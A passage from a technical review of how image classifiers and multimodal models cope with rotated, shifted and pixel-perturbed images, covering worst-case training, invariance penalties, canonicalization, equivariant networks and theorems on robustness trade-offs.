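With ten draws, the chance of finding an error is 89% if *p* is 20%, but only about 10% if *p* is 1%. Ten draws therefore find errors for most photographs with many harmful transformations, but miss most of those with few. This is why far more CIFAR-10 photographs were still classified correctly under worst-of-ten than under the grid. Even a grid can miss a narrow range of bad angles, so its result is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

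### Training against the worst case

Augmenting the training data with random rotations and shifts from the same range raised worst-case accuracy on MNIST to 95.79%. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 when the training range was wider than the test range, while accuracy on the original photographs fell by about 10 points.

Random augmentation spends much of its training on transformations that the network already gets right. Engstrom and colleagues tried choosing harder ones. For each training image they drew ten random transformations, ran the network on all ten, and trained only on the one with the highest loss. This approximates the objective

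minimise the average over (x, y) of max over g of L(f(gx), y),

where *g* ranges over the allowed rotations and shifts. A grid search at every training step would approximate it better but would take hundreds of times as long. With ten samples, training takes about six times as long as usual.

They also tried voting, which needs no retraining. The program makes several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. The next table gives accuracy in percent on the original images and under grid search.

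| | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, worst case | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.62 | 2.80 | 75.96 | 31.42 |
| Random augmentation | 90.02 | 58.90 | 65.96 | 32.90 |
| Worst-of-ten training | 91.34 | 69.17 | 76.14 | 52.76 |
| Worst-of-ten training and voting | 93.38 | 77.33 | 74.92 | 56.45 |

Worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by 21 points without lowering accuracy on the original photographs. Voting added less, and it depends on the network already being right for most small transformations of an image. With the standard CIFAR-10 network, voting raised worst-case accuracy only to 7.85% and lowered accuracy on the original photographs to 80.37%. On MNIST, it lowered the standard network's worst-case accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%.

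Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a direct penalty for changing the answer. In its simplest form, the training objective for each image is

L(f(x), y) + λ · max over g of ‖f(gx) − f(x)‖²,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Worst-of-ten training only asks for the right label on the transformed image. The penalty also asks for the same scores, so it still has an effect when both answers are right but one is much less confident. The best results came mostly from a version that measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

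With a slightly different network from Engstrom's, worst-of-ten training reached 71.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 775-point grid, and adding the penalty raised this to 77.47%. The penalty helped even more when training used one random transformation per image instead of the worst of ten, raising worst-case accuracy from 58.29% to 73.50%. Random transformations with the penalty therefore beat worst-of-ten training without it, and took much less computation. They also slightly beat a network with built-in equivariance to quarter turns and reflections, which reached 71.64% with random rotations in its training data. Gradient search is a poor attack but worked well for finding training examples. In one version of the penalty, it reached 77.80%, compared with 75.9% for worst-of-ten.

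These figures are probably slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose λ using worst-case accuracy on the test images. But the penalty improved accuracy over a wide range of λ, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The grid also seems fine enough, since searching 7,500 transformations instead of 775 lowered accuracy only slightly.

Yang and colleagues also proved that robustness to rotations and shifts need not reduce accuracy on the original photographs. The proof assumes that all possible photographs fall into separate sets, each containing slightly rotated and shifted versions of one picture, and that the correct label is the same throughout each set. A classifier can then give one answer per set without losing accuracy. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any invariant function.

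Experiments partly supported it. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street at varying tilts, training with the penalty raised accuracy on the original images from 95.48% to 96.13%, and worst-case accuracy from 18.85% to 92.71%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the original photographs fell from 92.11% to 90.41%. Besides the limited data, a possible reason is that the training program isn't given the limits of each set. It searches 30 degrees either side of each photograph's existing angle, so a photograph already tilted by 20 degrees may end up tilted by as much as 50.

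### Rotations over the full circle

Some photographs have no natural upright position. In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) measured average and worst-case accuracy over all whole-degree rotations. Their method, orbit mapping, is a form of canonicalization that chooses one image from each orbit with a fixed rule instead of a trained network.

The rule uses the image gradient, an arrow at each point in the direction in which the picture brightens fastest. The program blurs the image slightly, averages these arrows along two circles around the centre, and turns the image until the average arrow points up. If someone rotates the photograph, the average arrow rotates with it, so the program arrives at the same picture. The program finds the angle with a single calculation rather than a search. The rule fails when the average arrow has zero length, as it does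 for a plus sign, and becomes unreliable when the arrow is very short.

The table compares percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs. In the third row, training used the worst of ten rotations and a penalty like Yang's.

| | CIFAR-10, original | Average | Worst case | Skin lesions, original | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.98 | 40.06 | 1.31 | 93.82 | 91.73 | 82.52 |
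| Random augmentation | 85.54 | 75.99 | 44.71 | 93.30 | 90.81 | 82.30 |
| Worst of ten with penalty | 71.25 | 70.30 | 52.29 | 92.92 | 91.85 | 86.38 |
| Orbit mapping and augmentation | 85.40 | 81.82 | 71.09 | 93.41 | 92.13 | 88.55 |

On CIFAR-10, worst-of-ten training over the full circle lowered accuracy on the original photographs by more than 20 points, a much larger drop than within 30 degrees. Orbit mapping did far better in the worst case and lost about 9 points on the originals. Part of that loss is unavoidable in any method that treats all angles alike, since an ordinary classifier can rely on animals and ships appearing upright.

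Orientation is not a useful cue in photographs of skin lesions, because a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. The training photographs already contain lesions in every orientation, and even the standard network averaged almost the same accuracy on rotated images as on the originals. That average is misleading, because for about 11% of the lesions, the standard network was right on the original photograph and wrong at some other angle. Augmentation didn't reduce this share, probably because the data already varied in the same way. Orbit mapping with augmentation reduced it to about 5% and lowered accuracy on the originals by less than half a percentage point, so full invariance sacrifices little accuracy in this task.

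### Errors from redrawing the pixels

The original, average and worst-case figures differ because orbit mapping does not produce exactly the same picture at every angle. A digital image is a grid of pixels, and the pixels of a rotated image fall between those of the original, except after quarter turns. The program has to estimate their values by interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, bilinear blends the closest four, and bicubic blends sixteen. Each leaves slightly different jagged edges or blur, which can change both the calculated angle and the classifier's answer.

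The effect is large in images only 32 pixels wide. With orbit mapping and no augmentation, Gandikota and colleagues measured a worst-case accuracy of 74.49% with bicubic interpolation, 68.60% with bilinear and 34.57% with nearest-neighbour. Worst-of-ten training was also sensitive to the interpolation method. A network trained this way on bilinear rotations had a worst-case accuracy of 50.21% on bilinear rotations but 36.95% on nearest-neighbour ones. Training on all three kinds and adding orbit mapping gave between 61.75% and 77.25%. In a test on three-dimensional point clouds, which can be rotated without interpolation, a similar alignment rule made the original, average and worst-case accuracies identical.

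Robustness measured on rotated photographs therefore depends on the software that rotated them. The measurement may also overstate the risk outside the laboratory. Gandikota and colleagues point out that a camera photographing a tilted object samples it only once, whereas a test image is sampled a second time when software rotates it.

### Recognition of rotated photographs since 2025

The networks in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and most were small by present standards, but newer and larger classifiers still lose accuracy when photographs are rotated. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) rotated ImageNet photographs by random multiples of 45 degrees. They tested ResNet50, a convolutional network; ViT, a transformer for images; and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions from the internet.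 They then added their own canonicalizer, FoCAL. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| | Upright | Rotated | Upright with FoCAL | Rotated with FoCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 73.3 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 62.4 |
| ViT | 79.4 | 58.8 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 67.0 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

CLIP lost 10 points of accuracy under rotation, and the other two models lost more than 20. FoCAL tries all eight rotations of a photograph and keeps the one that looks most typical. The score depends partly on how strongly CLIP matches the picture to some class, and partly on how well Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can remove noise from it, since a generator does this best on pictures like those in its training data. FoCAL recovered most of the loss on rotated photographs but lowered ResNet50's accuracy on upright ones by 9 points. Redrawing the pixels also reduced accuracy here, since turning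 the photographs back by exactly the right angle still left all three models about 2 points below their upright accuracy.

Choosing one good view worked better than combining all of them. On CIFAR-10 photographs, CLIP scored 65.4% on its own, 82.8% with its outputs averaged over transformed copies, and 93.7% with FoCAL, which chooses one view. Engstrom and colleagues took votes only over copies rotated within 15 degrees of the input, whereas most copies spread over the full circle are at angles the model seldom saw in training.

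The uneven loss that made gradient attacks fail also complicates canonicalization, because it involves a similar search for the most typical angle. Lindner and colleagues found that random search beat gradient descent with the same amount of computation on all three datasets where they compared them. Random search followed by a few gradient steps from the best candidate did better still. On SI-Score, a test with cut-out objects rotated against new backgrounds, searching over 17 angles raised ResNet50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%.

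Small shifts also remain a problem, although an ordinary convolutional layer is equivariant to them. Most networks shrink the image between layers by keeping only some positions, so moving the input by one pixel can change which values survive. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, and a shift changes what each patch contains. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured worst-case accuracy on ImageNet when the crop moves slightly, as if the camera had moved. Of the models compared, the standard vision transformer lost the most accuracy, and a transformer redesigned to limit these sampling effects lost the least.

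For multimodal models, whether the answer should change when a picture is rotated depends on the question. The answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?" should be the same at any angle, but the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" may change. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, separated these two kinds of question and rotated the pictures through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, as they should, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

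Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels and tilts of 30 degrees to either side. GPT-4o changed its answer in 8% of trials with a shifted picture, but 19% of pictures had at least one shift that changed the answer. The two tilts changed 8% of answers on average and affected 15% of pictures, so they mostly affected different pictures, and one that passed at one tilt was hardly any safer at the other. Results for Gemini 2.0 Flash were similar. Both models are now several generations old. Because the test used so few transformations per picture, the figures are only a lower limit on what a full search would find.

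*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that rotating images made 390 of Qwen3-VL-2B's right answers wrong and 262 of its wrong answers right. Average accuracy for this small open model reflects only the net loss of 128, but someone who could choose when to rotate the image could cause all 390 errors. Larger models in the families tested were more accurate but no more stable, so scale alone doesn't seem to remove the problem.

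Some of the instability may come from redrawing the pixels, as it did on CIFAR-10. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) compared 49 ways of altering a picture and found that mild distortions of shape and even enlarging the image often harmed multimodal models more than noise or colour changes that look much worse to a person.

The content of the picture also matters. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether multimodal models could recognise two images as rotated versions of each other. All of them did well on photographs and worst on symbolic sketches. A photograph of a dog contains fur, ears and grass that identify it at any angle, while an unfamiliar written character has little except its shape. Rotation wasn't the only cause of the poor results on characters, since one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, often failed to recognise two identical images of an unfamiliar character as the same.

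## Rotation-equivariant image classifiers under geometric and pixel attacks

The training methods that protect a classifier against small rotations all require extra computation, and some reduce accuracy. Group convolution builds rotational symmetry into the layers, so it might seem to offer the same protection without these drawbacks.

Rotation equivariance may protect an image classifier against one kind of attack and do nothing against another. A geometric attack rotates, shifts or warps the image. A pixel attack slightly changes the brightness of the image's pixels without moving the object.

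### Geometric attacks

*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) compares three equivariant designs with ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. G-CNNs, Cohen and Welling's group-convolution networks, are equivariant here to quarter turns and mirror reflections. Harmonic Networks use filters made of circular waves, which in theory makes them equivariant to rotation by any angle. Oriented Response Networks rotate their filters during convolution.

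The attacks used rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, in one-degree steps, and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Another attack warped the image locally, using the network's gradients to push it towards each wrong label in turn. The table gives the percentage of attacks that changed a correct answer, so lower is better.

| | Error on original images | Rotation | Shift | Rotation and shift | Local warps |
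|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.68 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 92.6 |
| MNIST, Harmonic Network | 0.69 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 20.5 | 77.7 |
| MNIST, G-CNN | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.9 | 77.9 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, G-CNN | 6.1 | 52.1 | 66.5 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 30.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 6.8 | not tested |
| ImageNet, Oriented Response | 28.9 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 | not tested |

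The G-CNNs did better than the ordinary networks under every geometric attack, most clearly on CIFAR-10, where the success rate of rotation attacks fell from 77.9% to 52.1%. But the only tested rotation that belongs to a G-CNN's group is zero degrees, so the exact guarantee can't explain the improvement. Rotation symmetry also doesn't explain why shift attacks became less successful, since the ordinary networks have the same built-in treatment of shifts. The G-CNNs were also more accurate on the original images, so they may have learned better features.

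The ordinary network's error rates on CIFAR-10 are also suspiciously high. Engstrom's standard network misclassified only 39% of photographs under random transformations from a wider range. Dumont and colleagues noticed that their network seldom failed on birds, and suggested that it had learned nearly invariant features for that class. The network may instead have labelled almost every transformed image "bird". With ten equally common classes, that would produce errors on about 90% of transformed images, close to the measured 88%. It would also explain why the errors hardly depended on the angle of rotation (a correlation of only 0.07). If so, the G-CNN's large advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from comparing it with an unusually fragile network. On ImageNet, the equivariant design reduced the success rate of rotation attacks by only about one percentage point and was slightly worse against shifts.

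On MNIST, combined attacks succeeded against Harmonic Networks 20.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary network. These networks should have had the greatest advantage because their symmetry covers every angle, but shifts caused most of the damage.

All these figures are averages over attacks, not worst-case results. With whole-pixel shifts, there are 1,029 combinations of rotation and shift. If the G-CNN's errors on MNIST were spread evenly across images, its 3.4% average would mean that about 35 combinations cause an error on each image, so an attacker who could choose the combination would always succeed. In the worst-case tests by Yang and colleagues, training with a penalty did slightly better than built-in equivariance.

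### Why the protection is incomplete

Interpolation makes the symmetry inexact at every angle except quarter turns, as it did for orbit mapping. Storing the filters on a grid has the same effect. A Harmonic Network's filters are defined as smooth circular waves, but the MNIST version stored each one as a 5 by 5 grid of numbers.

Image borders also break the symmetry. Most networks pad the image with zeros so that filters can be applied at the edge. When the object moves, its distance from this padding changes, and so do the features near the padding.

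Layers that shrink the image cause further errors. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, give the exact condition for shifts. A network is invariant to shifts by any multiple of the product of its strides if it pads with pixels from the opposite edge instead of zeros, and averages over all positions after its last convolution. A layer's stride is the number of pixels its filter moves at a time. With three layers of stride 2, invariance is guaranteed for shifts by multiples of 8 pixels, but not for shifts of 1, 2 or 3 pixels like those in the attacks by Dumont and colleagues.

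### Pixel attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, calculates how the classifier's loss responds to each pixel, then changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. PGD usually finds more errors because it recalculates the gradient at each step.

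Dumont and colleagues found that FGSM and another gradient attack, DeepFool, defeated nearly every network they tested, so they concluded that equivariance added no significant protection against pixel attacks. By contrast, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that equivariant layers make a network more robust to FGSM and PGD without training on attacked images.

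Most of the networks replace only the first layer. In the parallel design, an ordinary convolution and one equivariant to 90-degree rotations both process the image, and the later layers receive both sets of features. A larger version adds a third, scale-equivariant branch. The weighted version of this three-branch network sums the features using learned weights instead of keeping them separate. In the cascaded design, the image passes through a rotation-equivariant layer and then through ordinary ones.

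On CIFAR-10, the parallel network with rotation and scale branches was the most robust of these. In the deeper, ten-layer networks, the cascaded and weighted designs had accuracy below 15% under the larger FGSM attacks and close to zero under PGD. The ranking changed on CIFAR-10C, a version of the dataset with 19 kinds of noise, blur and other damage. The next table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10C at two attack sizes.

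| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.28 | 1.34 |
| Parallel, rotation | 13.59 | 3.28 |
| Parallel, rotation and scale | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| Weighted, rotation and scale | 3.01 | 0.07 |
| Cascaded | 2.76 | 0.10 |

Three of the four designs with equivariant layers did worse than the ordinary network, including the one that had done best on undamaged photographs. None of the four is equivariant as a whole, because ordinary convolutions follow the first layer. The results therefore show how these particular combinations of layers behave, but are only weak evidence about the effect of symmetry.

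Wang, Uddin and colleagues also tested a ten-layer network in which every convolution is equivariant. At ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 73.01% under FGSM and 64.96% under PGD. These results are the best evidence for their claim, and the network is the only one of theirs that comes close to meeting their theorem's assumptions.

### Equal gradients need not be small

The theorem concerns the margin, which is the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of a rival. Let s(x) be the margin for an invariant classifier, so that s(gx) = s(x) for every quarter turn *g*. A quarter turn only rearranges pixels, so differentiating both sides gives

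∇s(gx) = g∇s(x).

Rotating the image rotates the gradient in the same way. The gradient's values move to different places but don't change, so its magnitude stays the same.

An attack has to reduce the margin to zero before it can change the answer. Dividing the margin by the largest gradient near the image therefore gives a distance within which the answer can't change. A method called CLEVER estimates this distance by sampling gradients. The theorem implies that the distance is the same at all four orientations. Wang, Uddin and colleagues conclude that equivariant networks are safer, but the distance could be equally short at all four orientations.

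A classifier that calls an image "bright" if its average brightness is above 0.5 is exactly invariant to quarter turns, and its gradient has the same size everywhere. But if an image has an average brightness of 0.501, darkening every pixel by 0.002, a fifth of the smallest attack in the table, changes the label.

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam had already drawn a more modest conclusion from the same symmetry in *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020). If a pixel change fools an invariant classifier on one image, the same change, rotated with the image, fools it on the rotated image. Pixel attacks therefore succeed equally often on the original and rotated images, but the symmetry does not determine how often.

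A second theorem in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* states that the gradient varies much less under small changes that move along an image's orbit than under changes that leave it. With quarter turns, however, the orbit is only four points, so every small pixel change leaves it. With rotations through every angle, the orbit is a curve, which covers only one of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. A pixel attack can use all the others, and Wang, Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that the network remains vulnerable to attacks in those directions.

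The case for protection therefore rests on the experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack of 0.01 is about a third of 8/255, a common test size for CIFAR-10. FGSM and PGD also depend on the network's gradients, which can be misleading. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network against three types of pixel attack. It seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. The 64.96% figure can't count as evidence of robustness without a test of this kind.

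### Training on wider rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam measured the robustness of ordinary convolutional networks and G-CNNs trained on different ranges of rotation. The maximum rotation varied from 0 to 180 degrees, with steps that included 60 and 120. Their G-CNNs needed training on rotated images because they end in fully connected layers. These layers give each position and orientation its own weight, so even an exact quarter turn can change the predicted class.

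As the range of training rotations grew, the networks' predictions stayed the same on more of the rotated images but on fewer of the images attacked with PGD. On MNIST, when an ordinary network was trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees, more than 80% of its predictions stayed the same under attacks of size 0.3. With training over the full circle, robustness fell by more than half at an attack size of only 0.1. G-CNNs showed the same pattern. The direction of the effect is clear, but the 80% figure is surprisingly high for a network that never trained on attacked images, which suggests the attack was weaker than usual.

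The researchers also tested the reverse by training networks on PGD attacks of increasing size. The networks became more robust to pixel attacks, but their answers changed more often when images were rotated by random angles.

In the follow-up, *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with shifts as well as rotations. Training on a wider range of rotations reduced the average distance from a test image to the nearest image that the model labelled differently.

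### A theorem with the 6-and-9 problem

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam offer a proof that some trade-off is unavoidable. It uses an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One pixel, x₀, equals *y* with probability *p* and −y otherwise. The other pixels come in *d* pairs, with averages

(+3y/√d, −3y/√d),

plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each pixel is a very weak clue, but adding up the first pixel of every pair identifies the class more than 99% of the time.

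The proof imitates a half turn by swapping the two pixels in every pair, with probability one half. The pixel attack changes each paired pixel by 6/√d, which is tiny in a large image but enough to reverse the averages. The theorem states that if p < 1 − δ, no classifier can reach an accuracy of 1 − δ on both the randomly swapped images and the attacked ones.

Apart from x₀, the swap turns one class into the other, just as a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. An image with y = +1 has pairs that average (+3/√d, −3/√d), and swapping them gives (−3/√d, +3/√d), which is the pattern for y = −1. This makes the task difficult because the classifier must still give the swapped image its original label.

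A random swap removes all information about the label from the pairs, leaving only x₀, so no classifier can be right more often than *p*. Since the theorem assumes p < 1 − δ, accuracy on the swapped images is below 1 − δ even without a pixel attack. The theorem is true, but it shows only that invariance is the wrong property for this task.

The 2021 paper replaces the swap. Each class now has a faint pattern of light and dark pixels taken from an error-correcting code, and a rotation moves the pixels around in a cycle without moving x₀. The code ensures that a rotated pattern differs from the original in at least three eighths of its places. As long as no rotated pattern is the exact negative of another, no rotation turns one class into the other. If *S* is a classifier's accuracy on randomly rotated images, the new theorem states that

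accuracy under pixel attack ≤ 1 − S(1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.6 and S = 90%, for example, accuracy under attack is at most 40%.

The labels do not conflict in this version, but the limit comes from accuracy, not invariance. The proof in the supplement to *Can we have it all?* applies a known trade-off between accuracy and pixel robustness to the rotated images. A classifier can be accurate only by using the faint pattern, and a pixel attack can reverse that pattern. A classifier that uses only x₀ is perfectly invariant and still has an accuracy of *p* under pixel attack, the highest any classifier can reach in this task.

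### Proofs in which the label stays the same

Tramèr and Boneh use a similar task in which rotation does create a conflict. Their images have one strong pixel, whose value is close to +1 or −1 depending on the class, and many weak pixels that lean slightly towards the same value. A small pixel attack can reverse all the weak pixels but not the strong one. A rotation or shift only rearranges the weak pixels, so their sum stays the same. But it can move the strong pixel to any of *N* positions, where the classifier may not detect it.

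A classifier that relies on the strong pixel therefore resists pixel attacks but not movement, and one that relies on the weak pixels resists movement but not pixel attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for every classifier, the average of the two error rates is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the last term shrinks as *N* grows. Always giving the same answer already achieves an error rate of one half. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, *N* is 49.

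Keeping the label is right here, because moving the strong pixel doesn't make an image look like the other class. But the task is harder than classifying most photographs, because the strong pixel moves alone into random noise. When a dog moves across a picture, its ears move with its head, and a network can use the arrangement to find them.

In the proof by Singla and colleagues, which doesn't need random noise, one class is a single white dot (+1) on a gray background (0) and the other is a single black dot (−1). Moving a dot doesn't change its color, so a classifier should be invariant to shifts.

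If the dot is always in the same place, a linear classifier, which adds up the pixels after multiplying each by a weight, can look at that one pixel. An attacker then has to change it by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. If the dot can be anywhere, the best linear classifier gives every pixel the same weight, and so measures only average brightness. In an image with *d* pixels, the attacker can reach the boundary by darkening each pixel by just 1/d. The total size of this change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is

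√(d · (1/d)²) = 1/√d.

For a 28 by 28 pixel image, the distance falls from 1 to 1/28. Singla and colleagues proved that very wide convolutional networks trained on these two images learn the same boundary, and ordinary networks came close to it in experiments.

Invariance doesn't necessarily make the distance short, however. A classifier could add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and answer "white" if the sum is positive. This rule is also invariant to shifts, but an attacker has to make a change of about 0.71 to change the answer, whatever the size of the image. The proof describes only the solution that training tends to find.

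Singla and colleagues found that, among networks trained on real images, more invariant networks were usually less robust. Their most controlled experiment varied only the padding of a one-layer MNIST network. As padding increased, the share of predictions unchanged by a random shift rose from about 18% to 98%, while accuracy under pixel attacks fell. They found a similar pattern among larger networks. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least shift-invariant of the convolutional networks and the most robust to pixel attacks. That comparison is weaker evidence because these networks differ in many other ways.

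The result reversed on one of the artificial datasets. The table gives the average size of the pixel change needed to fool each network, with 50 examples per class.

| | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves of different frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random pattern gives a new pattern unlike the old one, so an invariant network has to put many more different inputs in each class. Shifting a wave only gives another combination of the same sine and cosine, and the invariant network was about twice as robust on waves. The effect of invariance on robustness therefore depends on how much the transformation changes the data, as well as on the features the network learns.

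### Fragile features that survive the symmetry

Average brightness is invariant to rotation as well as to shifts, and *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman, 2026) traces a similar weakness in a rotation-equivariant classifier. The model, a quantum circuit, samples the image at equally spaced angles on rings around the centre, so rotating the image moves the samples around each ring. The researchers left the digit 9 out of the MNIST test so that rotating an image wouldn't change its correct label.

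Because of the symmetry, the model can use only quantities that stay the same when all the rings turn together. These include the average brightness of each ring and how the light and dark parts of one ring line up with those of another. Training determines which of these quantities the model relies on.

Krumtünger and colleagues altered the images to separate the information in each ring's average from the information in how its samples are arranged. Shuffling the samples within each ring destroys the arrangement but keeps the average, while subtracting the average removes it and mostly keeps the arrangement. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 84% to 35% with shuffling and to 55% with subtraction, so the model needed both kinds of information. On a two-class task made from CIFAR photographs, accuracy fell less, from 76% to 69% with shuffling and to 72% with subtraction.

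Models trained on shuffled images were consistently less robust to pixel attacks, and those trained without ring averages were more robust. A ring average is easier to change than the arrangement of light and dark, because raising every pixel in the ring by 0.1 raises the average by 0.1 at any orientation.

The researchers then trained the model on unattacked images but removed the ring averages from its final measurement. Removing them improved robustness on every dataset and reduced accuracy on unattacked images less than training on attacked images did. The attacks came from four non-quantum models trained on the same data, so the attacker had no access to the quantum model. A direct attack might also exploit weaknesses in the remaining features.

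### Training for both kinds of robustness

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath and colleagues tried several ways of combining rotated and attacked images in training. The table gives results for an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with rotations over the full circle and a PGD attack of size 8/255.

| Training | Original images | Random rotation | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.89 | 33.99 | 0.05 |
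| Rotated images | 85.00 | 83.78 | 0.00 |
| Attacked images | 80.08 | 33.07 | 44.88 |
| Attacked, then rotated | 85.46 | 83.99 | 0.00 |
| Rotated, then attacked | 81.03 | 33.19 | 45.80 |
| Images both rotated and attacked | 54.60 | 53.69 | 32.79 |
| Rotated, then gradually harder combinations | 66.58 | 63.04 | 37.16 |

Training for one kind of robustness and then the other fails because the network loses whatever it learned first. Training on images that are both rotated and attacked gives some robustness of each kind, but accuracy on the original photographs falls to 54.60%. The method in the last row increases the attack size and the range of rotations each time the learning rate drops. It recovers about 12 points of accuracy on the original photographs and improves both kinds of robustness.

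Part of the trade-off in the table also appears to be a loss of accuracy on unattacked photographs. When trained on attacked images alone, the network classifies 80.08% of photographs correctly, and 44.88% stay correct under attack, or 56% of those it got right. When the training images are rotated as well, it classifies 54.60% correctly and 32.79% stay correct, or 60%. The network gets fewer photographs right, but the attack is no more likely to overturn a correct answer. A network with more capacity might learn to handle both rotations and attacks with less of a trade-off, although these experiments don't test that.

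Tramèr and Boneh used smaller rotations and shifts, and let the attacker choose the worst ones. For each training image, they made a pixel attack and a geometric attack, then trained on both or on the more damaging one. The resulting networks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for a single type of attack.

A network can be robust to some geometric changes but not others. Sun, Li and Lin (2021) found in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* that training on pixel attacks made networks worse at handling rotations and shifts but better at handling local warps. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over a range of attack strengths fell from 57.28% to 18.94% for rotations and similar whole-image changes, and rose from 9.34% to 72.29% for local warps. They suggest that pixel attacks and local warps both push a network to rely on the outlines of objects, while rotations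 push it to use information from all over the image.

Their own method trains on all three kinds of attack and keeps adjusting the weight of each. With mild attacks, it was only one or two points better than equal weights. With stronger pixel attacks in training, equal weights reduced accuracy on the original photographs to 56.39%, while one setting of the adjusted weights kept it at 71.68% with similar robustness overall.

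An attacker can also combine a weaker pixel attack with a smaller rotation. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for certain linear classifiers the combination causes more errors than choosing the better of the two full-strength attacks for each image, and they found the same in trained networks. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) tested training methods against such combinations and got the best balance by alternating between types of attack during training. Even the best method was less robust than specialised networks in every setting except one, where a pixel attack followed a rotation and shift.

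## Objects turned in three dimensions

A photograph of a mug shows only the side facing the camera. If someone turns the mug, its handle may come into view and the picture printed on its front may disappear. A classifier should still label the object "mug". But the new photograph shows surfaces missing from the old one, so no program can produce it by rearranging the old pixels.

### Why no layer can guarantee the answer

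Let R(o) be the photograph of an object *o* from a fixed camera, and let *g* be a half turn of the object. Let o₁ be a mug with its handle directly behind it, and let o₂ be a cup that looks the same from the front but has no handle. The photographs R(o₁) and R(o₂) are identical, but after the half turn, R(go₁) shows a handle and R(go₂) does not. No rule can compute R(go) from R(o) for both objects, because it would have to produce two different images from the same one.

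A rotation in space acts on an object but generally not on a single photograph of it, because the photograph doesn't show the sides that the rotation would bring into view. The exception is a turn about the camera's line of sight, which only rotates the picture. For any other rotation g, the expression gx in the equation f(gx) = f(x) has no meaning when x is a single photograph. Group convolution and canonicalization both depend on a known action on the input, so neither can guarantee the same answer from every side. A network can learn what the backs of mugs usually look like, but it may guess wrong about a particular mug.

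Invariance to every viewpoint may also be too much to require. A pencil seen end-on can look like a small disc. A classifier that must give each object one label from every viewpoint would then have to give the pencil and the disc the same label, just as invariance to half turns forces it to give 6 and 9 the same label. It is therefore sensible to declare invariance only for viewpoints from which a person could name the object. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) also call classifying arbitrary poses an ill-posed task in *Strike (with) a Pose*, though they don't give a reason.

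### Rendered objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic. Twenty were vehicles and ten were street objects such as traffic lights. A graphics program drew each one against a plain background. From ordinary viewpoints, the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these drawings correctly, compared with 77.45% of real photographs, so using drawings did not make the objects harder to recognise.

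The researchers then rendered each object at random angles about all three axes and at random positions in front of the camera. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of poses. Distance partly explains the low accuracy, because the object looked small in many of the random positions, and most correct answers came from objects close to the camera.

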